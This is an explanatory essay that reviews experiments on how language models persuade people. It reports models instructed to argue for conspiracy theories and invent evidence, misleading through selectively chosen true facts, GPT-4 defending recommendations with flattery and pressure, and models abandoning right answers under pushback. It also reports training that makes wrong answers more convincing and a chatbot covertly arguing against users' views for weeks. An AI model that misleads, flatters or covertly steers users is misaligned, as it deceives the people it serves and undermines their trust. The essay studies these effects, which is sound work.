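The comparison between experiments has weaknesses. The researchers recruited a separate group for each experiment instead of randomly assigning people to the two sets of instructions. Participants in the third experiment were also about 11 years younger on average, and the researchers hadn't registered that experiment in advance. Still, debunking had much the same effect in all three groups, so the third group probably wasn't just harder to persuade.

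GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. In the fourth experiment, it was allowed to invent evidence, like the other models, but it argued for the theory in only 21% of bunking conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points, although the model had been told to raise it. Claude, Grok and Gemini also had their developers' normal safeguards, but they mostly argued for the theory as instructed. A capable model can therefore have a strong truth advantage, but whether it does depends on how its developer built it.

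Both results depend on the model detecting that the theory is false. GPT-4o could drop false claims because it could identify most of them. An instruction to be accurate can't remove a false claim that the model classifies as true.

### How true statements mislead

False claims weren't necessary to increase people's belief in conspiracy theories. Most of GPT-4o's claims for the theories were accurate, even without the accuracy instruction. Costello and colleagues found that in the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations in each of the first three experiments, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points, close to the average for each experiment.

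Psychologists use the term "paltering" for creating a false impression with true statements. A model can mention suggestive facts and leave out the innocent explanation, or place two true facts side by side so that one seems to have caused the other. For example, the CIA did run secret experiments on unwitting people. Mentioning this in an argument about some other secret programme makes that programme sound more likely, although it is no evidence that the programme exists.

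A small calculation shows how powerful selection can be. Suppose there are 20 independent facts that bear on a theory. Five of them are twice as likely to be found if the theory is true, and the other 15 are twice as likely to be found if it is false. By the standard rule for updating beliefs,

odds after = odds before × 2^(facts for) ÷ 2^(facts against)

Someone who starts with even odds and hears all 20 facts should end with odds of 1 to 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1%. If they hear only the five facts that favour the theory and take them for a fair sample, they end with odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. A fact-checker checking each statement in the conversation would find nothing wrong, because every one was true.

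People can allow for the way lawyers and salespeople pick facts to suit their case, because they know it is happening. Users don't usually think of an assistant that way. An assistant can also pick facts selectively without any intent to mislead, because when it explains why its answer is right, it will naturally mention what supports that answer, even if the answer is wrong.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

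Conspiracy theories are an unusual kind of falsehood, and most people have some idea of which side respectable opinion is on. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead. Participants answered ten two-option questions covering trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

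A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Persuader | Quiz takers alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

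Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. For DeepSeek, the gain was 8.3 points and the loss 17.5. The larger losses don't necessarily mean that wrong arguments were more persuasive. As Liu and colleagues point out, people who already answer 70% of questions correctly have only 30 points to gain and 70 to lose.

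Claude's right arguments had more effect than its wrong ones when we measure effect as a share of the answers that could have changed. The right arguments corrected about 41% of the errors people made alone (12.2 out of 29.8), while the wrong arguments turned about 22% of their correct answers into wrong ones (15.1 out of 70.2). Some of this large gap probably comes from what people already knew. Someone who is sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia is hard to persuade otherwise, while many wrong answers were presumably guesses, which are easy to change.

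When the effects are measured in odds instead of percentages, Claude had practically no truth advantage. Its right arguments multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.0, and its wrong arguments divided them by 1.9. DeepSeek was still more persuasive when it argued for wrong answers, with factors of 1.7 for right arguments and 2.2 for wrong ones. The size of the advantage therefore remains uncertain, but the quiz shows that models can mislead people on questions with checkable answers, even when a wrong answer costs those people money.

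Liu and colleagues also report compliance, the share of answers that followed the persuader. Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong, compared with 85.1% and 35.4% for human persuaders. People working alone would already have picked the right answer 70% of the time, so the gap between 88.6% and 45.7% doesn't measure the advantage of arguing for the truth. With two options, following a truthful persuader should be the same as answering correctly, yet compliance with a truthful Claude was 88.6% and accuracy was 82.4%, possibly because of how the researchers scored the forecasts. Claude's lead over humans was larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for right ones (3.5), although the high starting accuracy left less room for a lead on right answers. On the questions used in both experiments, DeepSeek had a clear lead only when it argued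 for wrong answers.

The models became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Participants' compliance with Claude began about 13 points above the rate for human persuaders and fell by about 1 point per question. Their compliance with DeepSeek began about 7 points above the human rate and fell by 0.8 points per question. Nearly all of the decline came from questions where the models argued for a wrong answer. When Claude was wrong, compliance fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the last. There was no reliable decline when Claude was right, or when human persuaders argued for either right or wrong answers.

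Quiz takers seem to have noticed that the model was unreliable. Once someone had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. No such difference appeared with human persuaders. It should have if the explanation were only that people who know more catch more errors and need less advice.

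The advantage of right arguments over wrong ones can grow as people learn that a source is often wrong. In the quiz, about half of the model's advice was wrong, and people knew many of the answers, so they often had the chance to notice. An ordinary assistant is right far more often, and its users ask about things they don't know. They may go a long time without catching an error, and by then they may have good reason to trust the assistant on most questions.

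### False claims in political arguments

Most political positions are neither true nor false, so experiments on political persuasion can't measure the truth advantage directly. But they can show whether the individual claims in an argument persuade people less when false.

In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

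- The instruction to focus on facts and evidence lowered the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
- The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March version of GPT-4o than for the less persuasive August 2024 version.
- Selecting open models' replies with a reward model lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

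By contrast, training models to imitate persuasive conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by 4.9 percentage points but barely changed how persuasive the models were.

A model that combined all of the most persuasive features made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The averages for the whole study were 5.6 claims and 16%. A listener therefore heard nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and about 16 accurate claims instead of about five.

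The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes probably runs out of well-established ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they allowed for the total number of claims. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, to use fabricated information, and this didn't make it more persuasive. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim in every 40. Still, false claims don't seem to be much less persuasive than true ones.

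The contest with human persuaders supports this. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

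Participants also rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this rating and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in these ratings. Errors in the automated fact-checking would make the correlation look weaker than it is. The question was also about dishonesty, and people can doubt a claim without thinking that anyone lied. But inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot, which suggests that most people didn't notice the inaccuracies.

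Accuracy also differed between political sides. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, claims by the pro-Trump model scored 22.5 points lower on a 0 to 100 accuracy scale than claims by the pro-Harris model. Models arguing for the right-leaning candidate also scored about 3 to 5 points lower in Canada and about 6 points lower in Poland. On the Massachusetts ballot measure, the two sides were about equally accurate. The gap in the American experiment also appeared when the researchers had twelve other models write opening replies to the same participants.

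The fact-checker was itself a language model, so it might have been politically biased. To test this, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, and the combined group agreed, on average, with every verdict. On a separate set of news articles, the model's ratings had also agreed with those of professional fact-checkers more closely than the professionals agreed with one another.

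The less accurate side wasn't clearly less persuasive. The share of Americans who intended to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points (interval 1.2 to 3.1) after a conversation with the pro-Harris model, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points (interval 0.6 to 2.3) after one with the pro-Trump model. In Canada, the model for the right-leaning Poilievre raised his share by 7.2 points, compared with 5.0 for Carney's. The candidates differed in many other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of accuracy.

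The models were trying to persuade, unlike an assistant that makes an honest error, but their errors are still relevant to ordinary assistants because in both cases the model makes false claims by mistake, without being asked to. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) conclude that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know" and spread errors unevenly, even when the models are instructed to stay truthful.

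### How large is the advantage?

When models are free to invent evidence, the truth advantage is close to zero on average, though it varies between models. When GPT-4o was instructed to stay accurate, the advantage was 6.4 points. About 3 of those points came from the arguments alone, so its arguments for mostly false theories still had around 70% of the effect of its arguments against them. The rest arose because the model sometimes abandoned the false side.

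A model that makes an honest error probably falls between these two cases, with arguments that have 70% to 100% of the effect of correct ones on a listener who starts out unsure. It has no permission to invent evidence, which should weaken its arguments somewhat. But it won't abandon the false side on its own, because it treats its wrong answer as correct, and it may support that answer with further claims that are also wrong. This estimate is inferred from experiments that instructed models to persuade people, mostly about conspiracy theories, and none of them tested honest errors.

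What the listener already knows may matter more than the quality of the argument. Most answers in the quiz were still correct when Claude argued for the wrong option, probably because many people already knew the answer. A user who asks about the dose of an unfamiliar drug has no such knowledge to check the argument against.

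## What happens when the model is wrong and does not know it?

An assistant that makes an honest error produces the false answer in the same way as its true ones, unlike a model told to argue for a falsehood. The damage depends on whether the user objects and how the assistant responds.

A model can make an honest error in two ways. It may assign a high probability to the false answer, so there is no internal sign of doubt. Or it may assign the answer a low probability and still write as confidently as when it is right, so the user can't tell the two cases apart.

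Many of the findings on persuasion should also apply to honest errors, because people respond to the reasons in a reply and never see the instructions behind it. Debunking worked about as well when the model had instructions only to inform, and most participants in the contest with human persuaders didn't notice inaccurate claims. Other findings may not apply, because an assistant without instructions to persuade may answer in two lines or back down at the first objection. Also, most participants in the experiments had already stated an opinion, while someone who asks when a deadline is usually has none and may accept the first date they read.

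### How often are confident answers false?

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on questions that people often type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), written by the nonprofit's founder, reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. In the clearest example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

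ChatGPT answered one in ten voting questions wrong, Copilot one in four, and Claude one in three. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the web interface. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes an earlier study that found nearly a third of voting answers faulty, though that study counted incomplete answers as well as wrong ones.

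None of these figures separates errors the chatbots stated flatly from errors they hedged. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, comes closer because it lets models decline to answer. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that isn't sure does better to decline. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the leading models scored only slightly above 0, which means they were wrong almost as often as they were right. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current leaderboard with 54.

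Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and scored 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a false answer to about two thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon's errors can't exceed about 14%, since no model got more than 68% right. The questions are deliberately difficult, so people will see fewer errors in everyday use, but even the best models often answer when they should decline.

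### What stated confidence is worth

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 difficult math and reasoning problems and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100. To score each model, they added its ratings for right answers, subtracted its ratings for wrong ones, and divided the total by 200.

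Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 69.0, which Saadat and Nemzer take as a sign of good calibration. But it also answered 84.5% of the problems correctly, and a model with that accuracy that rated every answer at 100 would score

84.5 − 15.5 = 69.0

The score could therefore come from a model that gave near-certain ratings to all 31 of its wrong answers, or from one whose ratings averaged 95 for right answers and 73 for wrong ones. So we can't tell from the score whether Gemini's confidence was informative.

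The scores of the other two leading models are more useful. If they had rated every answer at 100, GPT-5.2 would have scored 33 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 31. They scored 42.7 and 39.4, which is possible only if they were less confident when wrong. GPT-5.2's average rating was at least 29 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and Claude's was at least 24 points lower. A user who asked for a confidence rating would therefore have learned something about whether the answer was right. But the average rating for wrong answers could still have been as high as 71 for GPT-5.2 and 76 for Claude, so both models may have made many errors with high confidence.

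Researchers can also read confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on questions with two options. The raw probabilities were too extreme. The best-fitting correction lowered a raw 99% to about 80% and left an average gap of 9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The model's probabilities could therefore help warn users that an answer may be wrong, but an ordinary reply doesn't show them.

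Different measures of a model's confidence can also move in opposite directions during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports that the stated confidence of the open model Qwen2.5-7B fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy stayed the same or rose. The probability it assigned to the words of its answer often rose at the same time. A chatbot that sounds less sure after three objections may therefore be responding more to the length of the argument than to the quality of its answer.

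### Why models both hold on and give in

Kumaran and colleagues studied why models can seem unwilling to change their answers in one conversation and too willing in the next. They asked Gemma to choose which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. A second message then presented advice from a fictional model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. Because the adviser was fictional, the researchers could choose whether it agreed with Gemma, disagreed or gave no visible answer. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

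When the advice opposed its answer, Gemma changed the answer 85.0% of the time if it was hidden, but only 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Showing Gemma an answer labelled as its own made it less likely to change that answer. Without any advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence in that answer ended up 21 points too high.

The researchers compared Gemma's reaction to advice with the standard rule for updating probabilities. Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds should fall from 4 to

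4 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 1.7

which is a confidence of 63%, so the model should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as the rule allows, on average. In the example, that would take it from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma had close to the correct effect.

A model in an ordinary chat can see what it wrote, so it tends both to hold on to its answer and to overreact to disagreement. When Gemma could see its answer, it ended up about 9 points too confident after opposing advice. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies. But these models are now old, and the accuracy of a user who objects is rarely known.

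Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether a model just copies its earlier answer. They asked Gemma which of two numbers is even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answer 8.8% of the time. It usually kept right answers and dropped wrong ones because it could easily check them, but models' own errors tend to occur on questions that are harder to check.

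### Does firmness track correctness?

Saadat and Nemzer tested this on the same 200 problems by replying to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The table shows how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right.

| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers repaired | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers repaired |
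|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 (7%) | 10 of 69 (14%) | 93 of 131 (71%) | 11 of 69 (16%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 (1%) | 7 of 31 (23%) | 14 of 169 (8%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 (54%) | 6 of 67 (9%) | 30 of 133 (23%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 (8%) | 12 of 127 (9%) | 14 of 73 (19%) | 18 of 127 (14%) |

The models differed much more in how many right answers they lost when challenged than in accuracy. Claude and GPT-5.2 solved almost the same number of problems, but Claude lost most of its right answers after a flat contradiction, while GPT-5.2 lost more after a mild question. Developers have since released newer versions of all these models except Llama, and the experiment used only one wording of each challenge, so the percentages may not apply to current products or other wordings.

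When a model keeps its answer after a challenge, users need to know whether that answer is more likely to be right. After "You are wrong!", Gemini kept 155 of its right answers and was wrong both times on 20 problems. Even if it repeated the same wrong answer on all 20, 89% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 84.5% before the challenge, so keeping an answer was slight evidence that it was right. Claude kept 38 right answers and was wrong both times on 58 problems. If it repeated all 58 wrong answers, only 40% of the answers it kept were right, compared with 65.5% before the challenge. The true figure is higher if some of the 58 changed from one wrong answer to another, which the published counts don't show.

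How a model responds to an objection also depends on how much it can write before it commits to an answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave small open models multiple-choice questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Limited to 96 tokens (words or parts of words) for its reply, Qwen3-4B lost 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it lost 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points with the higher limit and hardly changed with the lower one.

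Lee describes the trade-off with a formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d

A challenge raises a model's accuracy only if a is below r / (r + d), where a is the accuracy before the challenge, r is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and d is the share of right answers that it changes to wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this limit is 76%, and its accuracy was 66%, so it gained. Applying the formula to Gemini 3 Pro after "You are wrong!" gives a limit of 81%, just below its accuracy of 84.5%, so its accuracy fell slightly. The more often a model is right, the better it must be at telling its wrong answers from its right ones for an objection without evidence to help.

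Confidence predicted only some of the cases in which a model abandoned a right answer. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%, even when it had room for a full reply.

### Errors that survive every objection

The corrections in Lee's experiment may depend partly on the multiple-choice format. If a model's first answer to a four-option question is wrong, switching to another option at random will give the right answer a third of the time. Tran asked for short answers without listing options, and found that objections almost never led to a correction.

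Tran followed 81 answers by Qwen2.5-7B that were still wrong after the model was asked once to answer again. Further requests corrected two. Starting a new chat corrected none, nor did offering the option to abstain. Given that option, the model abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. These were unusually persistent errors by a small model, but in further tests, four models also corrected few errors unless someone supplied an answer.

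So the model could change its answer, but without outside help it had no better one to give. Lee's long replies probably helped because a model can rework a calculation or eliminate options, but reflection can't produce a name or date that it never learned.

Plausible wrong answers from the user also turned many of the models' right answers into wrong ones. When Tran gave models a retrieved sentence that didn't contain the answer, the sentence corrected at most 16% of persistent errors and made up to 70% of correct answers wrong. People who already know the answer are therefore best placed to correct an assistant, but they need the correction least. Someone who questions a deadline only because it sounds wrong may get the same deadline again, or a different wrong one.

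Other small models did little better. Under pushback, the two models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

### When the model argues back

Simple tests of this kind record whether the model's answer changes, but not how the model defends it. A study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees recorded how GPT-4 defended its answers. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. In many of their 4,339 prompts, they asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions.

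When consultants checked GPT-4's recommendations, it defended them more intensely. It first added statistics and other information that supported the original conclusion. When the consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship. Walsh mentions no instruction to persuade, which makes the study one of the few observations of a model insisting on its answer during ordinary work. GPT-4's first response, adding many supporting facts, resembles what made models persuasive when they were instructed to persuade.

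The study is weaker evidence about honest errors than it first appears. Downes, a writer on education technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If several brands were defensible investments, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable choice. Walsh also does not report how many consultants accepted a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected.

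GPT-4's firmness is consistent with the tests in which models gave in, because a consultant's request for a justification invites arguments, while "You are wrong!" invites an apology. A model can also apologize without changing its answer. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B began 80% of its replies to a challenge on one set of questions by conceding, but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers.

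Models can be just as unclear when they correct a user's false statement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and found that models tended to object indirectly and mix in agreement. They were most indirect in Hindi and Yoruba. A study with 300 people suggests that this ambiguity may leave misconceptions in place. In the debunking experiments, the model had clear instructions to argue against the false belief, so those results may overstate how much an ordinary assistant helps when it stands by a right answer.

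### How people judge a fluent explanation

Most people see only the text of an answer and must judge from it how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They used 350 multiple-choice questions for each of GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, and 336 trivia questions for a version of GPT-4o. Each model chose an answer and then wrote an explanation. Participants read the question and the explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

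Nobody told the models to mislead, but they answered 45%, 50% and 37% of the questions wrongly. The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. The models' own probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than these readers did. The explanations did not convey the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

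Another 179 people read explanations that differed in length and in how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Wording that matched the model's real confidence narrowed the gap.

The researchers' choice of questions probably inflated the overestimate. They included many questions on which the models were unsure, so a reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too optimistic for that reason alone. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, though, because the researchers varied length themselves. The models are also old, and readers may have become more sceptical since.

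With more space to reply to an objection, Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its errors, but the other 57% stayed wrong. Given Lee's results, a longer defence of those wrong answers would probably have seemed more credible to a reader.

Training may be part of the reason. Developers train assistants partly by having people compare or rate answers, then making the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. When raters can't check an answer, they reward whatever looks correct. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that this kind of training made models' wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators, although nobody had asked the models to deceive them.

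Later findings fit this account without proving it. The newer GPT-4o in the *Levers* study was more persuasive and less accurate than the older one, though OpenAI hasn't said what its later training rewarded. Saadat and Nemzer cite research in which raters sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a right one. Training on approval could therefore lead a model to make false answers sound convincing and to abandon true ones as soon as the user objects.

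### People argue less with a machine

The tests of models assume that somebody objects. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people were less inclined to object when they thought they were talking to a machine. Tomaino and Jung had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the person's initial view.

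People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their views more. The same kind of model was behind every conversation, so better arguments can't explain the difference. Pilot studies suggested that people argued less because they saw little point in trying to change an AI's positions. They rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many described its positions as fixed or hard-coded.

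Tomaino gives no effect sizes, so the difference may be small. The difference also didn't appear when Boissin and colleagues compared a supposed AI with a supposed human expert in debunking conversations. Perhaps people also hesitate to argue with an expert, or perhaps they care more about defending a conspiracy theory than a preference for morning exercise.

It is often wrong to assume that an AI won't change its position. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 right answers in response to a three-word question. A user who doesn't argue avoids talking the assistant out of a right answer, but when the assistant is wrong, that user also never mentions the detail that didn't fit, such as a different date on a letter from the election office. In Tran's experiments, information of that kind was almost the only thing that corrected a persistent error.

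## Do the effects hold outside the experiment?

Most of the large persuasive effects were measured in people who had agreed to have the conversation. Researchers paid them, chose the topic, and connected them to a model that argued for one side. Outside an experiment, someone with no interest in a topic such as planning law wouldn't start that conversation, and someone with firm views on it could close the window when the chatbot began to argue. A 10-point effect on people who read the whole argument could therefore mean almost no effect on the public.

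Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps of persuasion: people have to receive a message before they can accept it. In its simplest form,

average effect on a population = share who receive the arguments × average effect on those people

In a standard experiment, nearly all participants talk with the model, but elsewhere the share can be very small. Researchers at Yale placed Facebook advertisements offering people a small payment to chat about politics with an AI. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, the advertisements went to 8,000 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) had at least two exchanges with the model. Even if those conversations moved people by 10 points, the average effect over all 8,000 would be 0.09 points.

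Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, a useful saving of a quarter to a half. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people. A chatbot's arguments cost very little to produce, so most of the $48 to $75 is presumably spent on getting voters' attention.

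Tadepalli's added point, that people who volunteer for a study probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, is a weaker part of the objection. Debunking worked on people who firmly believed their conspiracy theories, and strong opponents of the Massachusetts ballot measure also changed their views a lot. In the *Levers* study, most conversations went on well past the point where people could have left with their fee, so participants didn't need much forcing to stay.

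### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In November 2026 the political scientist Joshua Kalla published a direct test of the objection, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Kalla registered the experiment in advance and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

| Group | What happened | Effect on attitudes | Equivalent on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|---|
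| Stealth | For eight weeks, a custom-built chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| Unmodified | An ordinary chatbot with no such instruction | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Open persuasion | The ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

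If ratings on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the open conversation moved people by about 9 points, close to the 9.4-point average in the *Levers* study. The stealth chatbot moved them by less than 1. Kalla's participants were as persuadable as those in earlier experiments, so stubborn users or an unusually difficult issue can't explain why the stealth chatbot had so little effect.

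The stealth effect may be zero. With about 1,050 people in each group, and assuming that first ratings explain half of the variation in later ones, chance alone could shift the estimate by up to about 0.06 in either direction. The true effect could therefore be slightly negative or as high as 0.09, a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

The two kinds of persuasion differed in several ways. One was open and the other hidden, but openness is unlikely to have made the arguments more persuasive. In the debunking experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on British political issues, so the hidden arguments should, if anything, have had an advantage.

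Timing explains some of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, while the effect of a remark by the stealth chatbot in week two had six weeks to fade. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that over a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 shrank by the same proportion, it would be about 0.13, still almost four times the stealth effect.

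That leaves the amount of argument people received. The open conversation was a sustained case about one policy, whereas the stealth chatbot had to wait for users to bring the policy up. The average of 0.034 therefore includes people who seldom or never mentioned it. If the arguments affected only those who did,

effect on people who raised the topic = 0.034 / share who raised it

If a tenth of users raised the policy, the effect on them was 0.34, about as large as that of the open conversation. If half did, it was 0.07, and if everyone did, the quiet arguments had almost no effect. People use chatbots mostly for work, study and everyday problems, so one economic policy probably came up rarely. But we can't tell from the difference in averages how often it came up, or how persuasive the chatbot was when it did.

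Researchers could use the conversation logs to distinguish between the two explanations. Some users of the unmodified chatbot must also have mentioned the policy. A user's first mention of it comes before the stealth chatbot has argued for anything, so the people who mention it should be similar in both groups. Comparing their later attitudes would show how the arguments affected the people who received them, though less precisely than the main comparison because it would involve fewer people.

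The experiment is good evidence that a company couldn't substantially change its users' views on a policy by secretly altering an assistant for two months. It didn't test a chatbot that steers conversations towards the policy. A small average effect could also matter in a close election. If the 1 percentage point effect is real, it would amount to 100,000 of ten million users.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. That follows for the average user, but a user who does end up in an argument with a chatbot is much more like the group whose attitudes moved by 0.36.

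### Campaign texts and fake accounts

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections tried to start these conversations themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that texted voters using campaign-approved material, recorded what they cared about, and in some cases tried to change their minds. The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is sceptical of AI, used the technology because he wanted more voters to feel that someone was listening to them.

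In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of every 1,000 voters, then, 17 replied and about two or three stayed that long. Suppose that all who replied were as persuadable as the people in Kalla's open conversation, which is generous because some of them may have sent only one message. The campaign would then have gained

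1.7% × 21 = 0.36 percentage points

among the voters it texted. Attention is clearly the main limit here, though the reply rate alone doesn't show that the chatbots did badly. Strangers also ignore most texts written by people, and a fair test would send human and AI messages to randomly chosen voters. Nor does a reply rate measure how persuasive the chatbots were to those who answered.

Tadepalli also cites the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of this spending, lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

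Election results are a poor test of persuasion, however. Nobody assigned the advertisements at random, and a party that expects to lose may spend more, so the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The other side was campaigning too. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, such as who agrees to answer them and who turns out to vote. An effect of a third of a point, like the one estimated above for the texts, would be undetectable given a four-point polling error. Software can also make an advertisement cheaper without making it more convincing, so disappointing results from AI-generated advertisements are weak evidence about a chatbot that answers a person's own objections in conversation.

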